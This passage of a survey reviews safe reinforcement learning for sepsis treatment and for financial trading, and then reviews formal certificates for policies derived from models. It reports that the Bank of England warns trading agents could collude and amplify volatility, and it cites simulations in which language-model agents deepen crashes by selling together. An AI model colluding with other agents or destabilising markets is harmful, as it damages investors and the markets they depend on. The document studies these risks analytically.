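An agent that learns from records can go wrong by choosing a dose that doctors never gave, or by moving a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, add a guardian against both problems. They used 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, covering up to 72 hours in steps of four hours:

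1. Train a classifier to recognise combinations of patient state and dose that resemble the records.
2. Build a model of how patients respond to fluids and vasopressors, based on similar past cases.
3. Search the model for the policy with the highest expected reward, subject to limits on the expected amount of time spent with low oxygen, low urine output or unfamiliar combinations.

The full method had an estimated mortality of 1.38%, against 6.32% for standard care. If the estimate is correct, changing the doses of two standard treatments would prevent more than three quarters of deaths, which would be an extraordinary result. However, no patient was treated under the policy, and the records contain little direct evidence of how it would perform. The policy agreed with clinicians about 55% of the time. If agreement were independent across 18 steps, fewer than one of the 18,923 stays would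 be expected to match the policy throughout, so the estimate depends on stays in which treatment only partly followed it.

The guardian prevented some absurd behaviour. Without it, the same algorithm almost never agreed with clinicians, and Yan and colleagues could not calculate a mortality estimate. But the guardian did not always lower estimated mortality. Adding it to conservative Q-learning, which GLUCOSE also uses for training, raised the estimate from 4.86% to 5.53%.

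The reward is also poorly suited to preventing deaths because it gives more weight to improvements in mildly ill patients than to the same improvements in patients close to death. It equals 1 divided by the SOFA score, so a drop from 2 to 1 raises the reward by 0.5, which is 55 times as much as a drop from 11 to 10.

Yan and colleagues' statistical guarantee also looks too strong. Their formula requires only 13 recorded combinations to map the familiar region with 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, even though each combination has 15 dimensions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for estimating a proportion, would require about 15,000 combinations just to estimate the share outside a fixed region to that accuracy.

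### The vasopressin study

Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS, used reinforcement learning to decide only when to add vasopressin. It covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, the most hospitals of any of these studies. According to a 2025 summary of the same title from ESICM, the European intensive-care society, 3,608 of the patients were in the training data and the rest were for validation.

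In a review for the medical site JournalFeed, Lesnick gives the main results:

| | Learned policy | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients given vasopressin | 87% | 31% |
| Median time after onset of shock | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.20 | 0.37 |

When doctors' decisions matched the policy, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a baseline mortality of 40%, that ratio corresponds to a mortality of about 35%.

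The adjustment makes this stronger evidence than a simple correlation, and most of the validation patients came from hospitals that did not supply training data. But the adjustment can only account for differences that appear in the records. A doctor may withhold vasopressin because of something at the bedside that nobody wrote down. The policy would also change practice considerably, since at least 56% of patients would receive a drug that their doctors did not give them.

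The Bottom Line's critical appraisal, *OVISS*, notes that previous randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality. This is a reason for caution, but those trials did not test this timing rule, so they don't refute the result. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

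A randomised trial could settle the question. It would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings.

Researchers have already tested learned policies on some patients in other areas of medicine. Wang and colleagues published a proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning for type 2 diabetes in 2023, and Desman and colleagues drew on it in designing their clinician review. Proof-of-concept trials test whether a method is workable and are usually much too small to measure rare harms.

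### How much of this concerns the probability of death

Very little of this work measures the probability of a catastrophe under a learned policy. Yan and colleagues estimate mortality, but from patients who received other treatment. OVISS and the sedation study compare deaths among patients according to how closely their doctors' decisions agreed with a policy. The dead-end networks estimate the danger to individual patients but not the overall risk under the policy. The evaluations of GLUCOSE and the HIV policies report health scores but no death rates.

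None of these studies sets an upper limit on the probability of death and then checks whether patients stay below it. Yan and colleagues come closest by setting limits on low oxygen and low urine output, which are warning signs rather than catastrophes. Formal verification can calculate a probability of death in a mathematical model of sepsis, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the model represents real patients.

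The emphasis on averages is partly reasonable. Death is common in septic shock, so a policy that lowers average mortality prevents many catastrophes. Average mortality is less informative about harm that the policy itself might cause, such as a fatal overdose in one patient in 10,000. A policy could lower mortality from 40% to 35% and still cause such overdoses.

### Where several agents enter

A single program can set several doses at once, as in the sedation study. Giving each drug its own agent avoids comparing every combination of doses, but the agents then need to coordinate. If a fluid agent and a vasopressor agent both react to the same low blood pressure, each may give enough to correct it on its own, and the combined doses may raise it too far. The multi-organ study described earlier divides the work by organ, so its agents need to coordinate too.

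Wards that compete for beds have partly conflicting aims. Suppose one intensive-care bed is free. A patient on ward A has a 1% chance of dying with the bed and 2% without it, while a patient on ward B has an 8% chance with it and 20% without it. An agent that protects only ward A's patients would claim the bed, and the expected deaths across both patients would total 0.21. Giving the bed to ward B would reduce the total to 0.10.

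A clinician who works with an algorithm is a second agent, because people change their behaviour in response to its advice. Suppose an algorithm recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of cases and the doctor catches 90% of these errors, so 0.1% of patients receive a dangerous dose. If a better algorithm makes half as many errors, but the doctor comes to trust it and catches only 70% of them, that share rises to 0.15%. Testing the algorithm alone would not reveal this increase. Desman and colleagues divide the work by capping GLUCOSE at 10 units of insulin an hour and leaving larger doses to a doctor. These larger doses made up about 2% of recorded doses, so the doctor would still handle some of the most unusual cases.

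Simulated teams are still far from reliable. In *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which three agents resuscitate a patient. In the shorter of two tasks, the agents must put a board under the patient and give chest compressions. The longer task adds rescue breaths. With equally skilled agents, the best of four learning methods completed the shorter task in 85% of episodes and the longer one in 80%.

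The ranking of methods depended heavily on the simulator's rules. One method, MAPPO, succeeded in only 2% of chest-compression episodes with a team of specialists. When Ekpo and colleagues made compressions tiring, so that agents had to take turns, its success rate was 97%. A failure in this simulator means the team did not finish within 50 steps, not that a patient died.

Teams of language models can also check prescriptions. Ling, Lu and Chen (2026), in *PRISMATIC*, use six agents to write prescriptions for patients with several illnesses, based on hospital admission notes:

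1. The first agent organises the notes, and the second proposes a list of drugs.
2. A safety agent looks for harmful drug interactions, conflicts with the patient's conditions and unsuitable doses. Another agent looks for untreated problems and duplicate drugs.
3. An evaluation agent accepts the list or sends it back for changes.
4. The last agent compares the finished prescription with the one in the patient's record. The system then gives more weight to the kinds of error it has made most.

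With GPT-4o as the underlying model, 98.2% of the team's prescriptions had no known drug interaction. Without the safety agent, the figure fell to 79.0%, below the 89.1% for GPT-4o alone with a simple prompt. The improvement therefore depended on having an agent assigned to look for danger, since adding agents did not by itself make prescriptions safer. The step that learns from past errors may help less with rare catastrophes, because it uses a running average in which an error that appears once in 10,000 cases would soon lose its influence.

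A prescription without drug interactions can still be dangerous if it omits a drug the patient needs. The team's lists included only 57% of the drugs that doctors had prescribed, and exactly matched the doctors' list in 13.6% of cases, compared with 9.9% for the best single model. Some of the missing drugs may have been unnecessary, but the interaction measure cannot detect harmful omissions, and an empty prescription would get a perfect score even for a patient who needs a blood thinner to prevent a stroke.

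## Trading and hedging policies in finance

Catastrophe is easy to define for a single trading firm, which is ruined once its losses use up its capital. Economists studied how to limit the chance of ruin long before trading programs could learn. But as in the lending game, a rule that protects one firm can endanger others.

### Ruin and the safety-first rule

Suppose a firm has capital u and earns μ a year on average, with a standard deviation of σ. If its gains and losses arrive in many small, independent steps, and the firm keeps all its profits, the probability that it is ever ruined is

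P(ruin) = exp(−2μu/σ²)

With capital of 100, an average annual profit of 5 and an annual standard deviation of 20, the probability of ever being ruined is 8.2%. The probability is below one in a million in the first year and 2.6% within ten years, so a one-year risk check would miss the problem. Doubling the capital lowers the lifetime probability to 0.7%. Doubling every position raises it to 29%, because both the average profit and the standard deviation double. The formula underestimates the risk in real markets because it assumes that prices never jump suddenly.

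In *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), the economist A. D. Roy proposed choosing the portfolio with the smallest chance of a return at or below a disaster level d. An investor rarely knows the whole distribution of returns, so Roy used a bound that needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the return (Chebyshev's inequality):

P(return ≤ d) ≤ σ²/(μ − d)², when μ is above d

The safest portfolio by this bound is the one with the largest (μ − d)/σ. If the disaster level is a 20% loss, a portfolio with a mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15% has a ratio of 1.9 and a bound of 29%. One with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 9% has a ratio of 2.8 and a bound of 13%, so it is preferred under Roy's rule. If returns were normally distributed, the true probabilities of disaster would be 3.1% and 0.3%.

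A learning agent needs far fewer episodes to estimate a mean and a standard deviation than to estimate how often disasters occur. But these estimates have the same weakness as the fitted tail described earlier, because they make a fund that sells crash insurance look safe until its data include a crash.

### Hedging the worst outcomes

A hedge is a second position that gains when the first one loses. Suppose a firm will lose 100 if the market crashes, which has a probability of 2%. It can buy protection that pays 1 per unit in a crash and costs 0.04 per unit, twice the average payout. With h units, up to 100, three objectives give

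- mean loss = 2 + 0.02h
- VaR at 5% = 0.04h
- CVaR at 5% = 40 − 0.36h

An agent that minimises the mean or VaR buys no protection, while one that minimises CVaR buys all 100 units and reduces its CVaR from 40 to 4. It would buy all 100 at any price below 0.40, which is 20 times the average payout. The problem is harder for the option-hedging programs described earlier, such as POTPG, because they must adjust the hedge as prices move.

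Crash protection moves the loss to whoever sold the protection. A firm that can't find a seller can imitate protection by selling some of its shares after each fall in price and buying them back after each rise. This method, called portfolio insurance, works only if others buy while prices are falling. American institutions that used it were among the heaviest sellers in the crash of October 1987.

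### Why bank capital rules moved to expected shortfall

Banks must fund part of their trading positions with their own capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, began letting banks use their own models to calculate this capital from ten-day VaR at 1%. Its newer market-risk standard, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, replaces VaR in that calculation with expected shortfall (CVaR) at 2.5%.

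The main reason is that VaR, as explained earlier, ignores the size of losses beyond its cutoff.

The change of level keeps the two measures close when losses are normally distributed. With a mean of zero, VaR at 1% is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 2.5% is 2.34. The gap is wider when large losses are more common. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of market returns, expected shortfall is 11% higher than VaR.

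VaR's one remaining role under the new standard is to check banks' models. Supervisors count the days on which a bank's losses exceeded VaR, which should be about 2.5 in 250 trading days at the 1% level. Expected shortfall cannot be checked with an equally simple count.

The change is incomplete as of December 2026. Canada and Japan had adopted the standard by 2024, but the European Union and the United Kingdom postponed it to January 2027, and the UK gave banks that use their own models another year to switch. Banks in the EU and UK that use their own models continue to calculate capital from VaR until the new rules take effect.

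### How a prudent limit can deepen a fall

Suppose a fund has assets of 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own equity. Its leverage, which is assets divided by equity, is 10, and its lenders allow no more. If prices fall by 1%, its assets are worth 99 and its equity is 9, so its leverage rises to 11. With equity of 9 it may hold only 90, so it must sell 9 and repay debt. In general, a fund that keeps its leverage constant must sell

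leverage × (leverage − 1) × equity × price fall

which here is 10 × 9 × 10 × 1% = 9. The limit makes sense for the lenders, because it stops the fund from approaching insolvency with its full debt outstanding.

Now suppose many funds hold the same asset under the same limit. Each 1% fall makes them sell about 9% of their holdings. If selling 1% of those holdings lowers the price by 0.05%, the first round of sales lowers it by another 0.45%, which forces further sales. In total, the price falls by about 1%/(1 − 0.45), or 1.8%. If selling 1% of the holdings lowers the price by 0.12%, each round is larger than the last, and the price keeps falling until other buyers step in or the funds have nothing left to sell.

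A VaR limit can force a fund to sell even when it has lost nothing. If the fund estimates VaR from recent price movements and those movements double in size, it must halve its position. The new Basel standard reduces this effect by requiring banks to base expected shortfall on a past period of stress, so the figure depends less on recent conditions.

The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes recent examples of forced or automatic selling. Shares in AI-related companies fell sharply after the American midterm elections in November 2026, and some hedge funds amplified the fall by reducing their leverage. In South Korea, leveraged exchange-traded funds also amplified the fall by rebalancing. These funds aim to deliver a multiple of an index's daily return, so they follow the formula above. For example, a fund with leverage of 2 and equity of 100 must sell assets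 worth 10 after a 5% fall in the index. Spillovers to other markets were limited in both cases.

Keeping a buffer below the leverage limit weakens the loop. A fund with assets of 100 and equity of 12.5 has leverage of 8, so under a limit of 10 it can absorb a 2.8% fall in the value of its assets without selling anything. The buffer helps only if the fund is willing to use it. According to the Bank of England, banks keep more capital than regulators require, partly because of obstacles to using the official buffers. Its Financial Policy Committee wants a single buffer that regulators could release in a crisis and that banks could use without automatic restrictions on dividends and other payouts.

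### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. According to a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the two American market regulators, a large investor was selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. Its program kept sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Fast trading firms bought many of these contracts but limited their holdings, so they soon resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. The loop depended on volume instead of leverage, but it also came from rules that normally protect traders. Selling a fixed share of volume usually keeps a large order from moving the price, and a limit on holdings protects a fast trader from a sudden loss. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange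 automatically paused trading for five seconds.

### Language-model agents that sell when prices fall

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, published in September 2026, tests whether AI agents would deepen a crash of this size. The researchers first described various market conditions to three language models and recorded whether each would buy, sell or keep its shares. Without news, the OpenAI model never traded. When its position was already losing money, the DeepSeek model sold in 89% of cases after a 6% price fall. The Google model sometimes sold in that situation, but it also bought after falls if it had just acquired its shares.

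The researchers then simulated an hour of trading with agents that copied these measured decisions. Each agent held 300 shares, decided every four minutes and sold all its shares in one order. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price was below the share's true value of $100. Sales moved the price more when the price was volatile.

The simulation included two external sell-offs, a smaller one of 120,000 shares over ten minutes and a larger one of 220,000 shares over five. The table gives the average maximum price drop with 400 agents.

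| Agents and safeguard | Smaller sell-off | Sell-off the size of 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| OpenAI model | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Google model | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek model | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek model, with automatic halt | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek model, with loss limit | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek model, with exchange's own pause | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the size of the larger crash, although no attacker was involved and they owned only 120,000 shares between them. In that crash, their own investors finished 6.9% behind someone who had kept the shares. Faster decisions made the crash worse, with the price falling by 35.9% when the agents decided every minute.

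The automatic halt freezes the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, and the loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Both work without waiting for the language model. But the halt also stopped trading in calm markets, on average 0.6 times an hour with the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with the Google agents.

The action triggered at a loss limit matters as much as the level at which the designers set it. The researchers replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss, which sells the position at the same 3% loss and which many investors would regard as more cautious. The price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own triggers, as in the leverage loop.

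Nobody trained these agents on a risk objective, so the experiment does not test CVaR policies directly. It is still relevant because an agent trained to limit its own large losses could learn to sell when prices fall, especially if its simulator ignores the effect of many agents selling together. The size of the effect depends on how the artificial market is set up. With twice as many traders buying below the true value, the larger sell-off lowered the price by 4.6% without agents and by 8.6% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

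### Runs on a fund

Investors can also destabilise a fund by withdrawing their money. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026 by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared two kinds of AI investor in a simulated fund. One used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each action. The other was a DeepSeek language model that received the rules of the game in its prompt.

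The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. An investor who withdraws gets 1. The fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay each of them, so every withdrawal hurts those who stay. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else withdraws and 0.79 if the other 29 do. Withdrawing is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.76. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do, as in the earlier lending game.

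The Q-learning investors all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. In the middle range of θ, some language-model investors withdrew and others stayed. Their prompts were identical, but they formed different beliefs about what the other investors would do.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default by having the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoffs unchanged. The language-model investors behaved much as before, but the Q-learning investors now tended to withdraw even when staying had the higher average payoff regardless of what the others did.

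The cause is a learning problem known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. In this study, an investor's estimate moves 10% of the way toward each new payoff. Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone stays, and an investor correctly estimates the average payoff for staying at 1.6. Five defaults in a row lower the estimate to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1. The investor then withdraws and gathers the evidence that would correct the estimate only in random trials, which become rarer during training. The probability of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but training lasts 500,000 episodes.

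These agents were trying to maximise their average payoff, so their caution was a mistake. An agent that maximised the average of its worst 10% of outcomes would cause a run on purpose. Even if nobody else withdrew, it would stay only when θ was above 0.95, because at θ = 0.95 half of its worst 10% of outcomes pay 0 and half pay 2, an average of 1. An investor with only a small part of its wealth in the fund could avoid this by applying the risk measure to its total wealth.

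Withdrawals also depended on what the investors knew. In another version without default risk, each investor saw a slightly different, noisy estimate of θ. The language-model investors settled on a common cutoff and behaved almost as theory predicts. When the estimates were noisier, the Q-learning investors withdrew more often than predicted, but they did not all withdraw together.

The language-model investors responded calmly to default risk, whereas the DeepSeek agents in the crash simulation sold heavily. The two studies used different DeepSeek models, but the difference in prompts may matter more. The fund investors received an exact payoff formula and could calculate the average payoff, while the trading agents saw only recent prices, sometimes a headline, and their own gains or losses. Real investors are usually closer to the trading agents' situation.

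### Market makers

A market maker offers to buy and sell throughout the day and earns the spread, the difference between its two prices. Its main danger is holding a large inventory when the price moves against it. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, trained agents with a penalty for this:

reward = change in profit − ζ × inventory²

The weight ζ sets the strength of the penalty, and the agents were also penalized for any inventory left at the end. The penalty for an inventory of 20 is four times that for an inventory of 10, so an agent becomes less likely to buy more as its holdings grow. This protects each market maker, but if all of them build up large inventories during the same sell-off, they will all tend to stop buying at about the same time.

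Wang and colleagues compared an agent that pursued its own profit, an aggressive agent that tried only to reduce a rival's reward, and a hybrid that could shift between the two aims. The aggressive agent narrowed the spread, which makes trading cheaper for everyone else, but it also made the market more concentrated. The hybrid won a large market share and did less damage to its rivals.

The researchers also measured how often two agents had negative rewards in the same step and how often their prices nearly matched. Such measures could give early warning of joint losses, although the first counts a tiny loss the same as a ruinous one.

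The simulation can't show whether these agents would cause a crash, because its price moves at random regardless of their trades, and buy and sell orders arrive in nearly equal numbers. The adversary used in training, which controlled volatility and the flow of orders, may also have been too weak, since the main agent earned an average of 626 in the adversary's market and 506 in the ordinary one.

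### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England considers the use of autonomous AI in markets limited for now but expects the risks to grow. In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use such systems for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden warned that this could change quickly, and that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis.

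The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) described the risks from AI as likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee who gave a speech on AI and financial stability in 2024, warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

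The committee's assessment later that month still described the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions as limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The article also gives results from an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority:

| Type of agent | Share of responding firms that use it |
| --- | --- |
| Supports decisions that people make | 80% |
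| Acts within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Has conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Has broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover financial firms' use of agents in general, so they do not show how many agents trade. They also give each firm equal weight, although a few large firms with autonomous trading agents could matter more than many small ones.

Breeden suggested two kinds of safeguard. One is a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models, similar in purpose to the halts that worked in the crash simulation. The other is to include public policy goals in the agents' own objectives, for example by penalizing an agent for selling into a sharp fall. But a fund that holds back while its rivals sell may suffer a larger loss, so firms have a reason to leave the penalty out unless everyone must include it.

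*Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, places language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market. Its aims include finding out what makes the agents act alike and which interventions change their behaviour.

### Could varied AI traders steady markets?

AI traders could make markets more stable if enough of them buy when others have to sell. In the leverage example, a 1% fall grew to 1.8% because every fund sold 9% of its holdings for each 1% fall. Suppose half of the holdings belong instead to funds without debt, which buy 3% more for each 1% fall. Net sales are then 3% of all holdings for each 1% fall, and the total fall is about 1.2%. An AI agent that is good at estimating what a company is worth and has cash to spend could be one of these buyers.

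The simulations offer some support for this view. When the researchers divided 400 agents equally among the three language models, the 2010-sized crash deepened to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek agents alone, partly because the OpenAI agents did not sell when prices fell. The language-model fund investors also avoided the runs that default risk caused among the Q-learning investors.

But variety helps only when it adds agents that hold or buy. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also tested agents with five different investor personalities, including a long-term saver and a momentum trader, who follows recent price movements. This made the DeepSeek crash less severe, at 14.1%, but made falls worse with the OpenAI model because the momentum traders sold during them. The 2010-sized crash deepened from 9.2% to 12.7%, and the smaller sell-off caused a fall of at least 5% in every run,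 whereas it caused no such falls when all the agents had the same prompt.

The optimistic case also assumes that AI agents can recognise a bargain and afford to buy it. Their ability to recognise bargains is hard to assess, partly because many studies don't explicitly report transaction costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems tested in simulated or live trading or on past data, and only 47 of the studies did so. Even an agent that recognises a bargain may be unable to hold it, since a fund that buys with borrowed money may have to sell if the price keeps falling. The number of different AI models in a market is therefore a poor guide to its stability. Regulators would learn more by testing how much each firm's agents buy or sell after a simulated 5% fall in price.

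## Guarantees derived from a model or simulator

A mathematical proof can cover every case that a model allows, including catastrophes too rare to appear in any test, whereas a test with a simulated 5% fall covers only the cases that the regulator tries. The proof's value depends on exactly what the researchers have proved and on how closely the model matches the real hospital or market.

### Converged, certified and safe

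Many proofs about learning algorithms show convergence, meaning that the policy eventually settles, but a settled policy can still be dangerous. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that Lagrangian training converges to the solution of a constrained MDP under strong duality, which roughly means that some penalty weight on cost reproduces the constraint exactly. Even then, the constraint limits only the expected cost.

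It is a stronger claim that the policy an algorithm returns meets a safety limit with a stated level of confidence. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, keep this claim separate from convergence. One of their two algorithms improves a policy by gradient steps. They prove that it ends, on average, close to a point where small changes no longer help, but that point may be far from the best policy and may be unsafe. The algorithm therefore tests the finished policy:

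1. Choose the allowed failure probability δ, a margin ρ and an acceptable chance ζ that the test gives a wrong result.
2. Run the policy for 2 ln(2/ζ)/ρ² new episodes.
3. Accept the policy if its observed failure rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ. Otherwise, return "UNRESOLVED".

With ζ at 5%, a limit of 1% and a margin of 0.5%, the test takes about 300,000 episodes. With a limit of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05%, it takes about 30 million. The episodes must be new because an algorithm that picks the best of many policies on one set of episodes tends to pick one that did well on that set by chance.

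A certified policy can still cause a catastrophe after a hospital or a trading firm installs it, because the certificate applies only to episodes from the simulator. Real patients may respond differently, a sensor may fail, or other agents may change their behaviour. No calculation inside the simulator can rule these out, so a claim that the deployed system is safe also needs evidence from real data.

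### Checking every policy in a sepsis model

Probabilistic model checking calculates exact probabilities instead of estimating them from episodes. The user supplies a model that specifies every transition probability and a question, such as "What is the highest probability of survival without severe organ dysfunction?", translated into a formal language. The program answers the question by solving equations similar to the one given earlier for the smallest probability of death.

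*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this method to a public sepsis model based on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. Of the model's 717 states, one is a starting point and each of the others represents a group of similar patient conditions. The 25 actions are combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. An episode counts as a death if the patient dies within 90 days.

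The table shows the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy can produce in this model. Severe organ dysfunction means a SOFA score in the worst quarter, and high lactate is a sign that tissues are short of oxygen.

| Outcome | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival | 63.3% | 87.51% |
| Survival without ever having severe organ dysfunction | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| Severe organ dysfunction together with high lactate | 20.5% | 41.5% |

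In this model, the choice of doses can therefore change survival by at most 24 percentage points, and 12.49% of patients die even under the best policy. The best figure in each row may require a different policy, so a hospital might not be able to achieve them all at once.

Gross then trained a neural network to choose the doses. The network first learned to copy the optimal policy, which the model checker had already found. It then trained for 25,000 episodes with a shield, a component outside the policy that here replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The model checker confirmed that the trained policy reached the maximum survival of 87.51%. This was expected because the network had copied the optimal policy, but the check does not depend on how the network learned. The check can also work for larger models, because it excludes actions the policy would not choose. Here, that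 reduced the possible transitions from 112,821 to 35,045.

In 93.4% of states, the most influential of the network's 47 inputs was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross warns that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This does no harm inside the model, because every state has one fixed set of measurements and the previous dose helps the network identify the state. In a hospital that doses differently, the same dose might go with a quite different condition, and the policy could fail even though the proof is correct.

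The proof covers only the model, not patients. The records behind the model date from 2001 to 2012, and grouping patients into 716 conditions discards detail. The model's creators intended it as a benchmark and say it should not be used to guide medical practice.

Errors in the estimated probabilities also tend to make the best policy look better than it is. The model has 17,925 combinations of state and action. If every patient contributed 20 time steps, each combination would have only 19 observations on average. Suppose that, in one state, all 25 treatments really have a 10% chance of causing death, and that each has 19 observations. There is a 97% chance that at least one treatment has no recorded deaths. A program searching for the safest policy would choose that treatment, and the model checker would correctly calculate the treatment's risk in the model as zero.

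### Learning with a certificate

Lu and Yi's other algorithm allows for such errors. It starts with a chance constraint on exceeding a budget for an episode's total discounted cost. As in the earlier method for static CVaR, the state includes the remaining budget. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Divide the budget into small units, rounding the starting budget down and every cost up. With a budget of 2, an allowance of 0.1 for costs in the distant future and units of 0.1, the agent starts with 19 units, and a cost of 0.25 uses three of them.
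2. For every state and action, draw n next states from a simulator and record how often each appears.
3. For every state and action, find all the transition probabilities that are reasonably consistent with those draws. Make these sets large enough that, with 95% confidence, every one contains the true probabilities.
4. For each policy, work backwards through a table of pessimistic failure probabilities. With state s, remaining budget b and time h, the entry is q(s, b, h) = max over plausible p of Σ p(s′) q(s′, b′, h + 1), where b′ is the budget left after the current cost. At the final time, q is 1 if the budget is exhausted and 0 otherwise.
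5. Among policies whose failure probability at the start is at most δ − 3ρ/4, return the one with the highest estimated reward. If there are none, return "UNRESOLVED".

Rounding and the maximum in step 4 can only make a policy look more dangerous. Suppose a problem has as many state-action combinations as the sepsis model, and each action can lead to at most two next states. If 10,000 draws for one action include no failures, the table still allows for a failure probability of up to 0.22%.

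The plausible sets depend on the state and action but not on the policy. If they all contain the true probabilities, the table gives a valid upper bound for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. Testing each policy separately would require allowing for the chance that some policy does well by luck, and the sepsis model has roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, not counting those that randomise or depend on past losses.

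Lu and Yi prove that the algorithm succeeds with high probability if the total number of draws is at least about

k × S × A × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

multiplied by a constant and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, k is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to, and γ is the discount factor. Success means that the returned policy satisfies the original chance constraint. Its expected reward must also be within ε, plus any error by the planning program, of the best policy that meets the rounded constraint with a margin of ρ.

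They also prove a matching lower bound. In the worst case, any algorithm that succeeds at least two thirds of the time needs a number of draws proportional to S × A times the same expression in brackets. So for fixed k, a better algorithm could reduce the worst-case number of draws only by constant and logarithmic factors.

### What the certificate costs

Take a problem of the same size as the sepsis model, with 717 states, 25 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a safety margin of 0.001. Before constants, the safety term is

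717 × 25/(0.01 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.8 trillion draws

or 100 million for every combination of state and action. The margin cannot be larger than the allowed failure probability, because no policy can fail less than 0% of the time. Certifying a limit of one failure in 10,000 episodes therefore needs a margin of 0.0001 or less, which raises the term to about 180 trillion.

This rate describes the worst case, and some problems are much easier. In a simulated power grid with an allowed failure probability of 15%, Lu and Yi's algorithm picked the best policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 draws per combination. The worst case also covers failures that are not rare, whose rates can be harder to measure to a given margin. It takes about a million episodes to distinguish a failure rate of 50% from one of 50.1%, whereas 3,000 episodes without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate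 is below 0.1%.

Some other risk objectives need even more data. Mortensen and Talebi prove that, when entropic risk is reapplied at every step, the number of draws must grow exponentially with β/(1 − γ) in the worst case. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.2, their lower bound is about 12,000 times the rate for an ordinary average, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Lu and Yi's guarantee also depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. It requires a fixed limit, k, on the number of possible next states. In the sepsis model, the action that Gross's policy chooses can lead to 49 next states on average, so k would be at least 49 and would raise the upper bound by that factor.

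The guarantee also assumes a planning program that can solve step 5, although Lu and Yi show that finding the exact best policy is NP-hard. With γ at 0.99, their proof uses budget units of at most 0.00008 and about 1,400 time steps, so for 717 states and a budget of 10, each policy's table would have about 130 billion entries.

Finally, the algorithm needs a simulator that can start in any state with any action. Nobody could put patients into a chosen condition and try each dose 100 million times. A computer that makes a million draws a second could make 1.8 trillion in three weeks, but the certificate would then apply only to the simulator. The sepsis model doesn't need sampling because its transition probabilities are known. The method is more useful for a simulator whose probabilities nobody can write down, if it has few enough states to list. An artificial market with hundreds of traders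 would have far too many states.

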